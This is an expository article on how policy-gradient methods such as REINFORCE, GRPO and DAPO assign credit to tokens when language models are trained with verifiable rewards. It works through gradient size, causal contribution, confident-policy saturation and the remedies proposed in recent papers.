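# Gradient size and causal contribution in policy-gradient credit assignment

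## How a policy gradient gives credit, and what causal contribution means

Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. The system tries something, receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well it did, and changes its own settings to make choices followed by high rewards more likely. Developers now use these methods to train large language models in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

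A solution to a hard problem may run to thousands of words, but the reward is a single number given at the end. Training has to divide that number among all the choices that led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) defines it as finding which actions are causally responsible for the result. But the policy gradient contains no model of causes. It strengthens or weakens each choice by an amount that follows from a short formula, and it is not obvious whether that amount has much to do with causal responsibility.

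### From a sampled action to an update

A policy is a probability distribution over the actions available to a system in a given situation. The system acts by sampling, which means drawing one action at random according to those probabilities. It then receives a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The basic rule for learning from such draws is REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined it for networks whose units produce random outputs. After each trial, every adjustable weight w in the network changes as follows:

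change in w = α × (r − b) × e

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward and b is a baseline, a reference level for the reward. The last factor, e, is the derivative with respect to w of the log probability of the sampled action. Later writers call the vector of these derivatives over all the weights the score. A small step in the direction of the score makes the sampled action more likely. The factor (r − b) determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

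The rule uses a single sampled action and no information about how that action led to the reward. Williams proved that, when all weights share a learning rate α, the average change in the weights is still exactly α times the gradient of the expected reward. Expected reward is the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) × R(a), where π(a) is the probability of the action and R(a) is its average reward. Only π(a) depends on the weights, and its gradient equals π(a) times score(a), the gradient of ln π(a). The gradient of expected reward is therefore the sum of π(a) × R(a) × score(a), which is the average of reward times score over actions drawn from the policy. Reward times score for a single draw is thus a noisy but unbiased estimate of that gradient.

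Subtracting a baseline b does not change this average, provided that b does not depend on the action drawn. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The average score is therefore zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a constant. A good baseline reduces noise. For example, suppose a model solves a problem three times in four. With b = 0, each success has weight 1 and each failure has weight 0. With b = 0.75, a success has weight 0.25 and a failure has weight −0.75, so the update depends on how far each result is from the model's average on that problem.

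The quantity r − b is then an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an outcome or action was than the average expected from the same starting point. The exact definition is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected reward in situation s before the choice and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after choosing a in s. In modern terms, REINFORCE changes the weights by the learning rate times the advantage times the score.

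### One advantage for a whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes this as a series of decisions. In each one, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The action's only immediate effect is to add that token to the end of the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The score is the gradient of the log-probability, so the score of the response is likewise the sum of the scores of its tokens.

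At each position, the score has a simple form with respect to the logits, the raw numbers (one for each token in the vocabulary) that the softmax function turns into probabilities. It is a vector with 1 for the sampled token and 0 everywhere else, minus the vector of probabilities, so it shrinks towards zero as the sampled token's probability approaches 1. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the model's weights.

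Williams had already extended REINFORCE to episodes of many steps with one reward at the end, by adding up the scores of all the steps and multiplying the sum by r − b. He reported that this version was especially slow, which did not surprise him, because it works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". For some years the usual remedy in language-model training was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network, the value network, predicts the expected reward at every token. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this gives each token its own advantage, whereas methods without a value network give every token the same one.

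Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) belongs to the second kind. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, because a value network is often about as large as the model under training and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group for comparison:

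advantage of a response = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight responses reach the right answer. The eight rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, which is called a broadcast advantage. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the policy gradient.

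*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the same formula but changes which prompts are used and how tokens are weighted. It discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong and samples others until the batch is full. It also weights all tokens in the group equally, whereas the original GRPO averages within each response first, which gives a token in a 2,000-token response a tenth of the weight of a token in a 200-token one.

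Both algorithms also use clipping. When training takes several steps on the same batch, a token stops contributing to the gradient once the ratio of its new probability to its old one has moved too far in the direction its advantage favours. The usual limits are 0.8 and 1.2. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, because a limit of 1.2 lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1.

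Mishra and colleagues prove that under GRPO the advantage does not depend on a token's position. They call this a failure of credit assignment because a crucial step and filler receive the same credit. The theorem is correct, but equal advantages do not imply equal updates. Each token's contribution to the gradient is the advantage times that token's own score, as in their formula, and scores differ greatly from token to token. So the remark that such training reinforces every token in a response equally is wrong if it refers to the size of the updates.

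The other qualification is that the average update is sensitive to what each choice does, even though no single update isolates that effect. A filler word that makes no difference to success turns up in right and wrong responses alike, so over many samples the positive and negative pushes on it cancel. A word that raises the chance of success turns up with positive advantages more often than the baseline rate would predict, so a net push remains. Williams described this as measuring the correlation between variations in local behaviour and variations in overall performance. GRPO departs somewhat from this ideal because a response's own reward enters its baseline, which shrinks the average update a little, and because dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. If the model makes a choice the same way every time, there is no variation to correlate with performance.

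Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, give the standard objection to the broadcast advantage, which is that a solution that sets up a problem correctly but errs in its last step is penalized for its good steps too. They tested a remedy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They cut each solution into six segments, sampled four new continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the share of continuations that ended correctly. After equal numbers of updates, this finer credit was 1.5 percentage points ahead of plain GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, and with an equal token budget the finer credit finished 14.3 points behind. The broadcast advantage therefore survives partly because it needs fewer tokens per update, and many updates with coarse credit work better than a few with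 finer credit, at least in models of this size.

### Uncertain positions and unlikely tokens

Much of the research on update size sorts tokens by how uncertain the model was when it wrote them, and the word "uncertain" covers two measurements that are easy to confuse. Token entropy is the uncertainty of the whole next-token distribution at a position:

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and p is that token's probability. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The other measurement is the probability of the one token that the model actually drew. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, are careful on this point: entropy belongs to the distribution at a position, whichever token comes out of it, and the same word can have a high entropy in one place and a low one in another.

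An experiment that selects tokens by entropy and one that selects them by the probability of the drawn token use different sets of tokens, although the sets overlap. Suppose one token at a position has a probability of 0.6 and forty others have 0.01 each. The entropy is about 2.15, which is high; in over a million tokens that Wang and colleagues collected from the model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, more than half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01. Yet the model will most likely draw the token at 0.6, which is a likely token from an uncertain position. Now suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and ten others have 0.001 each. The entropy is only about 0.08, but about once in a hundred draws, or fifty times over 5,000 such positions, the model will draw one of the ten, which is a very unlikely token from a confident position.

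### Two senses of causal contribution

Causal contribution also needs a definition, because an effect is a difference between two cases and somebody has to choose the second. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, defines credit as the difference in reward between the choice made and a reference choice from the same state. Zhang adds that changing the reference, or the way of continuing after the choice, changes the quantity being defined. Two kinds of comparison recur in the literature.

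The replacement effect is the change in the probability of success when one option is taken instead of another at the same point. With two options, it is a single number Δ, the chance of success after the first minus the chance after the second. We can measure it by keeping the text up to that point, inserting each option in turn, and letting the model finish many times after each.

With more than two options, there is no obvious single alternative to compare an action with. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) proposes comparing it with the policy's average outcome, and shows that the causal effect defined this way is exactly the advantage, Q − V. This definition is reasonable, but the effect it gives depends on how often the policy takes each action. In the paper's example, an agent earns 1 for going up and 0 for going down, and the choice affects nothing later.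 The replacement effect of up over down is 1 for any policy, but the advantage of going up is 0.9 for an agent that goes up one time in ten and 0.1 for an agent that goes up nine times in ten.

The removal effect is the drop in the probability of success when a token, a step or a computation inside the network is deleted or masked. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) measures this effect by hiding a span of reasoning from the model and recording how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The measure does not compare the removed part with an alternative. The result depends on whether the later steps are kept fixed or the model generates them again, since a model that generates them again can often restore what was missing.

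An everyday example separates the two. A courier has to be 75 miles away by noon and expects to average 80 kilometres an hour. She converts 75 miles to 120 kilometres, divides by 80 to get an hour and a half, and decides to leave at half past ten. The conversion is routine, and she does it without wondering whether to. If she had skipped it and divided 75 by 80, she would have left just after eleven and arrived more than half an hour late, so the removal effect is large. The replacement effect depends on the alternative. If she had converted the speed to 50 miles an hour instead, she would have left at the same time, and the effect would be zero. If she had divided by 1.6 instead of multiplying, she would have allowed only 35 minutes and arrived nearly an hour late.

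The two can also differ in the other direction. Suppose she notes that the bridge on her route is open. She would have driven the same way without the note, so its removal effect is zero. But if she had noted that the bridge was closed, she would have taken a long detour and arrived late.

The conversion is a troublesome step for a policy gradient because success requires it, yet the model is never uncertain about it. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, so, ignoring clipping, their updates can differ in size only because their scores differ. The score depends on the policy's probabilities and on how the network produces them, and it contains no information about the reward. Update size could still follow causal contribution if the model were uncertain at the same points where success is decided, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. This leaves open whether update size follows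 the replacement effect, the removal effect, or neither.

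## A worked example with a confident and an uncertain choice

A single choice between two options is enough to show that an action's update size need not match its causal contribution. The calculation requires an explicit formula for the score, which takes a few lines to derive.

### The score of one sampled token

Write z_j for the logit of token j. The softmax function gives the sampled token c the probability

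p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k)

where the sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary. Taking the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction:

ln p_c = z_c − ln Σ e^(z_k)

When one logit, z_j, increases slightly, the term z_c changes only if j is the sampled token, and then at a rate of 1. The other term, log Σ e^(z_k), changes at the rate e^(z_j) / Σ e^(z_k), which is p_j. The score is therefore 1 − p_c at the sampled token's logit and −p_j at every other logit.

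Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model draws the most likely one, the score is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). If it draws the least likely one, the score is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). The entries sum to zero in both cases, so the sampled token's logit gains as much as the others lose in total.

Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, works out the length of this vector. Its square is (1 − p_c)² plus the squares of all the other probabilities, which simplifies to

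squared length = 1 − 2p_c + S

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. In the example S is 0.54, so the likely token's score has a length of 0.37 and the unlikely token's a length of 1.16. The length approaches its maximum, √2, when the model draws a very unlikely token while another token holds nearly all the probability.

These are sizes at the logits, but training changes the weights. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for the last layer of the network, where the length of the weight gradient is the length of the logit score times the length of the layer's input. The input's length is nearly constant in modern models. The paper assumes that the same proportion holds for all earlier layers. The logit score is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a token changes the network, but it doesn't measure the change.

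### The typical size of a score

The model draws token c with probability p_c, so the average squared length is the sum of p_c × (1 − 2p_c + S) over all tokens. The three parts of the bracket contribute 1, −2S and S:

average squared length = 1 − S

For the three tokens this is 0.46. S is also the chance that two independent draws give the same token, which Li calls the collision probability. One minus S is the fork probability, the chance that the two draws differ. In *DEEPO*, Zhuang, Pan and colleagues (2026) call the result a standard identity and note that it equals the trace of the Fisher information, the matrix that another update rule, the natural gradient, uses to rescale its steps.

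Token entropy, H, sets an upper limit on this average. The average of ln p over the model's own draws is −H, and the average of p is S. A logarithm curves downwards, so the average of the logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. Hence −H ≤ ln S, and

1 − S ≤ 1 − e^(−H)

*ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to use software tools, proves this and adds that the two sides are equal only when all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely. Otherwise the limit can be loose. In the earlier example, where one token has a probability of 0.6 and forty others have 0.01 each, the entropy of 2.15 limits the average squared length to at most 0.88, and the actual average is 0.64. Low entropy guarantees that scores are small on average, but individual scores can still be large. In this example, the squared length ranges from 0.16 for the likely token to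 1.34 for any of the forty others.

To find expected credit, we have to bring the reward in.

### Expected credit for two options

The model chooses between two options, X and Y. Their probabilities depend only on z, the logit of X minus the logit of Y, and the model draws X with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The score with respect to z is 1 − p if the model draws X and −p if it draws Y.

Let q_X and q_Y be the chances of success after each option, so that the replacement effect Δ is q_X − q_Y. The overall chance of success is

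p × q_X + (1 − p) × q_Y = q_Y + pΔ

Only p depends on z, and it changes at the rate p(1 − p). The expected gradient is therefore

p(1 − p)Δ

Sampling gives the same result on average. The model draws X with probability p, and that draw contributes q_X × (1 − p) on average. It draws Y with probability 1 − p, and that draw contributes −q_Y × p on average. The sum of these contributions, weighted by their probabilities, is p(1 − p)Δ.

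For any number of options, the expected gradient at an option's logit is the option's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses this general form of the formula in its proofs. With two options, the advantage of X is (1 − p)Δ, so the expected gradient is p(1 − p)Δ, as before.

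A policy faces three choices. At A, the policy is nearly certain and the outcome depends entirely on the choice. At B and C, the policy is undecided, but the choice at B affects the outcome slightly and the choice at C doesn't affect it. The mean absolute score is the average size of the score, ignoring its sign, and equals p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

| Choice | p | Δ | Score if X | Score if Y | Mean absolute score | Expected gradient |
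|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1 | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.05 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

B receives about a quarter more expected credit than A, with a twentieth of the effect. The order would reverse if the policy were slightly less sure at A, since the two are equal when A's p is about 0.987. (Squaring the effect would also reverse it, as the forking value does.)

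The expected gradient is the rate at which success rises as z rises. At A, the policy already takes X 99 times in 100, so always taking it would add only 0.01 to the success rate. At B, the policy can still add 0.025. Ranking B above A is therefore correct as a guide to where improvement remains, but it is badly misleading as a measure of how much success depends on each choice, because every response that takes Y at A fails.

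The defence holds only when the confident choice is right. Suppose p at A is 0.01, so the policy nearly always takes Y and fails. The success rate could rise by 0.99, but p(1 − p)Δ is still 0.0099. The expected gradient is therefore the same as when p is 0.99 and the policy nearly always succeeds.

### Noise and expected credit

The table's last three columns show quantities that discussions of gradient size often confuse. The score of one sample depends on which option the model drew. The typical size of the score depends on how uncertain the policy is, and the expected signed update depends on both that uncertainty and Δ. Score lengths are identical for B and C and about 25 times smaller for A, but these lengths alone do not indicate their effects.

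To see what happens in individual trials, we assume specific success rates. At A, X always succeeds and Y always fails. At B, success follows X 52.5% of the time and Y 47.5%. At C, it follows either option half the time. The baseline is the average success rate for each choice, which is 0.99 for A and 0.5 for B and C. The update is the advantage times the score, leaving out the learning rate.

Every update at C is then either +0.25 or −0.25. If the model draws X and succeeds, the advantage is +0.5, the score is +0.5 and z rises by 0.25. If it draws X and fails, z falls by 0.25. For Y, the signs are reversed, and all four cases are equally likely. C therefore receives large updates that cancel on average, but not exactly in any particular run. After 100 draws, if p stays near a half, z will typically have moved a net distance of about ten steps in a random direction.

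The updates at B have the same two values, but +0.25 occurs in 52.5% of trials and −0.25 in 47.5%, so the average is 0.0125. A single trial is not enough to distinguish B from C. Even the average of 400 trials at B is only about as large as its standard error, the typical distance between a sample average and the true one. So most of the movement at an uncertain choice can be noise even when the choice has a real effect.

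### How a broadcast advantage adds noise

C's updates would all be zero if the algorithm used the exact advantage of each option, because both options lead to success half the time and neither is better than average. C gets updates of 0.25 because the algorithm uses the result of the whole response, which depended on something later in the response. With exact advantages, B's updates would also have no noise. X would have an advantage of +0.025 and Y of −0.025, so either draw would raise z by exactly 0.0125.

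*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of a policy-gradient estimate into three parts, which come from the situations the system visits, the action it takes in each, and what follows that action. All the noise at B and C comes from what follows, while all the noise at A comes from which action the model took, because the option settles the outcome there. Tucker and colleagues measured the three parts on a simulated humanoid robot, using the total reward of each attempt. Once they had subtracted the average outcome for each situation, what followed an action contributed much more noise than the choice of action did. A robot's movements are very different from text, but a language model with one reward at the end has the same problem at every token.

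A broadcast advantage adds this noise to every choice in the response. In a response with one choice like B and 99 like C, each with its own logit, a success pushes all 100 sampled options up by 0.25, and a failure pushes them all down by 0.25. The whole update has length √100 × 0.25, or 2.5, while the expected update has length 0.0125 and is nonzero only at B. The algorithm can distinguish B from the other choices only by averaging over many responses in which those choices vary.

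How fast the noise grows with length is unclear. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a correction to his own tutorial, notes that a response of T tokens has T variance terms and T(T − 1)/2 covariance terms, so the variance could grow with the square of the length in the worst case. But the proof by Lin and colleagues gives a reason to expect slower growth. Given everything written so far, the next score averages zero, so the scores at two different positions are uncorrelated. Without the reward, their variances add up to a total that grows in proportion to T if the positions are alike. Correlations can arise only through the reward that multiplies every score, to the extent that the reward depends on several tokens together. Li and colleagues likewise compare the sum of the scores to a random walk.

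Jang adds that rewards at intermediate steps would reduce the noise, since each token would then be credited or blamed only for rewards that came after it. But nobody has a reliable way to score individual tokens.

A saturated choice's small score limits the credit it receives, but also reduces the noise that later steps add to its update. Suppose the problem is harder, so that X at A leads to success only half the time because of later steps. A draw of X then moves z by about 0.005 up or down, a fiftieth of the movement at C.

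### Rare corrections of a confident choice

A's credit is spread very unevenly across draws. In the original version of A, where X always succeeds, 99 draws in 100 give X, with an advantage of 0.01 and a score of 0.01, so z rises by 0.0001. The other draw gives Y and the response fails, with an advantage of −0.99 and a score of −0.99, so z rises by 0.98, almost four times the size of any update at B or C. That one draw supplies 99% of A's expected credit. With this baseline, when a confident choice causes success, the model learns almost nothing from succeeding and learns mainly from the rare draws where it chooses something else and fails.

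The same arithmetic applies to the confident mistake, where the policy takes X only once in 100 draws. Each failure after Y produces a tiny correction, while the rare success after X produces one of 0.98. Zhuang and colleagues describe confident errors as "gradient-invisible", which is true of the typical update but not of the rare success. In practice, the policy may never draw X during training. With GRPO and groups of eight responses, 92% of groups would contain no X, so all eight responses would fail. Zhuang and colleagues concede that reweighting tokens cannot help in such a group, since its advantages are all zero.

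The baseline affects how credit is spread over the draws, but not the average credit. Li and colleagues derive a baseline that minimises noise by weighting each response's reward by the squared lengths of its scores, so that responses likely to cause large updates count for more. If we apply this weighting to A alone, the failing draw has probability 0.01 and a squared score of 0.98, while the successful draw has probability 0.99 and a squared score of 0.0001. The failure therefore gets 99% of the weight, and the baseline falls from 0.99 to 0.01. A success now has an advantage of 0.99 and a score of 0.01, and a failure has an advantage of −0.01 and a score of −0.99. Both raise z by exactly 0.0099, so there is no noise left at A. At B and C both options have the same squared score, so the weighted baseline is the ordinary average and their noise doesn't change.

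The result would be less clean in a real response, because the method adds up the squared scores of all the tokens so far, so one rare draw would count for less. Li and colleagues still report that the method let four responses per prompt match the performance of 32, with 66% fewer tokens on single-turn mathematics problems. On a set of competition problems from 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 30.3% with their baseline and 25.3% with GRPO, counting each method's best result during training. The method treats a large score as a sign of noise to control rather than as evidence that a token deserves credit.

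*How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to make up for small scores by giving confident tokens more weight. It multiplies positive advantages by a factor that grows as token entropy falls, and leaves negative advantages unchanged. At A this would strengthen the 99 tiny updates and leave the large one as it is. Doubling the advantage of every success would raise A's expected credit only from 0.0099 to about 0.0100, although the effect would be greater on harder problems, where successes have larger advantages. The complete method raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from 29.0% with GRPO to 32.7%, but it also damps unstable updates and gives more responses to some problems than to others, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra weight caused the gain.

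Tool use is the nearest practical case to A. Lin and colleagues train models to call software functions and compute the reward largely by comparing the function names and parameters with a reference answer. The model writes those tokens with low entropy, and they determine most of the reward by design. The method, ResT, first gives more weight to types of token with lower average entropy, then raises the weights of the reasoning and parameter tokens as training proceeds. On API-Bank, a test of tool use, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.7% with ResT, 66.5% with GRPO, and 65.8% when ResT's weights were held constant. Constant weights also did worse than GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but better on a 4-billion-parameter one.

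The mixed result makes sense because a fixed weight at a position multiplies its expected credit and its noise by the same number. Weighting can shift the balance between A and C, but only if whoever sets the weights already knows which kind of token matters. In tool use, the reward rules show this. In a mathematical solution, low entropy alone is not enough to tell whether a saturated choice decides the answer or makes no difference.

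## Why a confident policy is slow to change

Because p(1−p)Δ is as small for a confident mistake as for a confident success, a policy saturated on a worse action can take a very long time to recover. Researchers studied this problem in small theoretical examples before it came up in language models. The two-option choice is enough to calculate how long recovery takes.

### Recovery time with exact gradients

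Let p be the probability of X, the better option. Suppose that training follows the expected gradient exactly, in very small steps, so that there is no sampling noise. The logit z then changes at the rate

dz/dt = p(1−p)Δ

The probability changes at p(1−p) times the rate of the logit, so

dp/dt = [p(1−p)]²Δ

When p is close to 0 or 1, the small factor p(1−p) slows learning in two ways. It makes the logit move slowly, and it makes the probability respond weakly to changes in the logit. At p = 0.01, the squared factor is about 640 times smaller than at p = 0.5.

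The time needed to get from one probability to another is the integral of 1/[p(1−p)]² between them, divided by Δ. The integral is the difference between the values at the two ends of

F(p) = 2 ln(p/(1−p)) − 1/p + 1/(1−p)

F is zero at p = 0.5, about −13.3 at 0.1 and about −108.2 at 0.01. Raising p to 0.5 therefore takes about 13/Δ time units from 0.1 and about 108/Δ from 0.01. Nearly half of that longer time is spent raising p from 0.01 to 0.02. Starting from 0.001, reaching 0.5 takes about 1,013/Δ. One time unit is roughly one step at a learning rate of 1, or a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

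The same function gives the time a policy takes to become more confident in the right action. Raising that action's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 takes another 108/Δ, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about 905/Δ more. The chance of choosing wrongly shrinks like 1/(Δt), so halving it takes about as long as all the training so far.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that this rate holds generally. With exact gradients and a separate logit for every action, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps falls in proportion to 1/t, and no faster. The paper's upper limit on the shortfall is 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If c is 0.01, the limit is 10,000/t. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can never exceed 1, and the limit is uninformative for the first 10,000 steps.

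### When the best action loses ground

The better of two actions always gains probability, however slowly, but when there are three, the best one can lose probability to another, even with exact gradients. The 2020 paper gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps, but if the first two are swapped, it takes more than 7,000 steps to escape from an inferior action.

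A confident policy is slow to change because each logit changes by the action's probability times its advantage. In the bad start, the average reward is 0.149, so the best action has an advantage of 0.851 and the second-best has 0.751. But the second-best action is five times as likely, so its logit rises by 0.038 while the best action's rises by 0.009. The policy moves towards the second-best action and saturates there.

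*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains why the policy then favors the second-best action for so long. The worst action pulls the average reward below 0.9, the second-best action's reward. This gives the second-best action a positive advantage and raises its logit further. With these rewards, the best action's logit rises faster than the second-best's only if the best action is at least four times as likely as the worst.

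Their remedy is an update that Osband (2026) introduced in *Delightful Policy Gradient*. It multiplies each action's term by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal, −ln p. In its extreme form, the update drops the terms of all actions with negative advantage, so the worst action's term no longer raises the probability of the second-best action. The update moves away from the same bad starting policy much faster.

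The remedy removes the trap, but the two-option case is still slow. If we drop the negative term there, the expected update becomes p(1−p)²Δ, which at p = 0.01 is 99% of its original size. Mei and Osband describe their limit on the escape time as logarithmic, but its denominator also includes the total starting probability of all the other actions, so a more confident policy can still take much longer to escape. They also construct a case with shared parameters in which the remedy leads to an inferior policy, although it did help a small neural network that classified handwritten digits recover faster.

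A more common remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds the policy's entropy, times a constant τ, to the reward. In the two-option example, this changes the expected gradient to

p(1−p)(Δ − τz)

At p = 0.01, z is about −4.6. With Δ = 1 and τ = 0.2, the bonus almost doubles the speed, but the speed is still multiplied by p(1−p). *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that regularised training converges exponentially fast to the optimum of the regularised objective, at a rate that depends on how small the action probabilities become.

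That optimum is not the best policy, however. In the example, the policy stops at z = Δ/τ, which gives p = 0.993 when Δ is 1 but only p = 0.56 when Δ is 0.05. With the bonus, the policy therefore stays almost undecided when the choice has a small effect. The paper suggests turning the bonus off after a first stage, but notes that the right length for that stage depends on the gap between the best two rewards, which is unknown.

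### Escaping through noise

*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) leaves the reward unchanged and changes how each sampled action updates the logits. It drops the probability vector from the score, so only the sampled action's logit changes, by the full advantage. If the baseline is the true average reward, the expected update stays the same because the average advantage is zero.

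When a policy strongly favours one action, the usual and alternate updates differ greatly in size. Suppose the policy samples an action with a probability of 0.99 and receives a reward 0.5 above the baseline. The usual update raises that action's logit by 0.005, and the alternate update raises it by 0.5. With the alternate update, random variation in the reward can therefore move the logit up and down until the policy samples other actions more often.

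Garg and colleagues tested this with three actions whose average rewards were 0, 0 and 1, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. They set the initial logits to 10, 0 and 0, so the policy took the first action more than 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, averaged across 150 runs, the policy learned to act well with the alternate estimator but learned nothing with the usual estimator or the exact gradient. Poor sampling alone therefore cannot explain the failure. When they removed the noise from the rewards, no method moved the policy away from the first action.

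A baseline that is too high also helps. Every reward is then below the baseline, so the favoured action's logit falls and the policy becomes more uniform. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, an initial baseline of 4 greatly helped the alternate estimator, while a baseline of −4 made it worse than the usual one, even when the policy started out uniform.

The same effect appeared in two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Acrobot, when the researchers swapped the left and right actions halfway through training. On MountainCar, the usual estimator, with the settings that worked best before the swap, never recovered. The alternate estimator recovered because its baseline still predicted returns of about −200 after the actual returns had fallen below that. The difference between the estimators was smaller on Acrobot.

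In these experiments, the policy tries the better action often enough to learn from it only after noise and error have moved it away from the worse one. Training on checked answers involves less noise and error. When every response in a GRPO group fails, the alternate estimator's update is also zero.

### Saturation on an outcome in language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) extended the study of this problem to language models in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, using GPT-2 and T5-base. They proved that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. That standard deviation is near zero whenever almost all responses earn the same reward, so the gradient can nearly vanish even when the model spreads its probability over many differently worded responses.

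They considered near-deterministic output an unlikely problem for language models, except in extreme cases. That may have been fair for whole responses from 2023 models, but saturation at single positions is now common, as the entropies that Wang and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B show.

Three of the seven datasets in their benchmark contained many prompts whose rewards were low and barely varied. On one of them, NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of text, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training on reference answers. But these correlations don't show whether some prompts' rewards changed little because the gradients were small or because the model failed to find good answers.

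Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the exact gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over certain labels, and then, for some examples, rewarded a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. They proved that, for a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning takes grows at least in proportion to the inverse of the initial reward variance. In the two-option example with Δ = 1, that variance is p(1−p), and its inverse at p = 0.01 is 101, close to the 108 time units above.

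Of the remedies tested, a short supervised phase worked best. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.10 on its own and 0.54 after a supervised phase. Raising the sampling temperature or adding an entropy bonus did not improve on 0.10. A supervised phase with only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps still led to 96% of the final reward that a full phase gave.

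Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, published a tighter bound in October 2026. They study tasks with three outcomes. Success earns 1, an error earns 0, and a safe fallback, such as admitting that the problem is too hard, earns a reward c in between. If one outcome has probability p_o, the length of the expected gradient is at most

G(1 − p_o)

where G is twice the maximum number of steps times the largest possible gradient of a logit. The proof is short. The gradient of each outcome's probability is that probability times a vector no longer than G. The three probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and we can eliminate the gradient of the dominant outcome. The terms that remain have coefficients no larger than the probabilities of the other two outcomes, which sum to 1 − p_o.

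For a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, this bound contains a factor of 0.01, compared with about 0.21 in the 2023 bound. The new bound shrinks as fast as p(1−p). It applies to the average gradient, and Arora and colleagues leave the gradients of individual samples to later work.

They also trained models with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses in a group. With a fallback reward of 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up declining every mathematics problem in its training set. In Minesweeper, with a fallback reward of 0.5, a 4-billion-parameter model ended with no successes and no errors.

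These collapses are consistent with the bound, but something else must have started them. In a maze task, RLOO could learn a useful policy when the fallback reward was below the model's success rate. When the fallback reward is above that rate, falling back earns a higher expected reward than attempting the maze, so the gradient itself leads towards the fallback. Once a model no longer samples any successes, its sampled gradient is zero, whatever the expected gradient is.

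To solve this, Arora and colleagues maximise a weighted sum of two logarithms, of the probability of success and of the probability of avoiding an error. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, which cancels the small factor. In Minesweeper this gave 77.4% successes and 6.0% errors with the same fallback reward. But the algorithm estimates the probability of success from the successes in each group, so it still has to sample a success before it can learn how to succeed.

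### Dividing by the Fisher information

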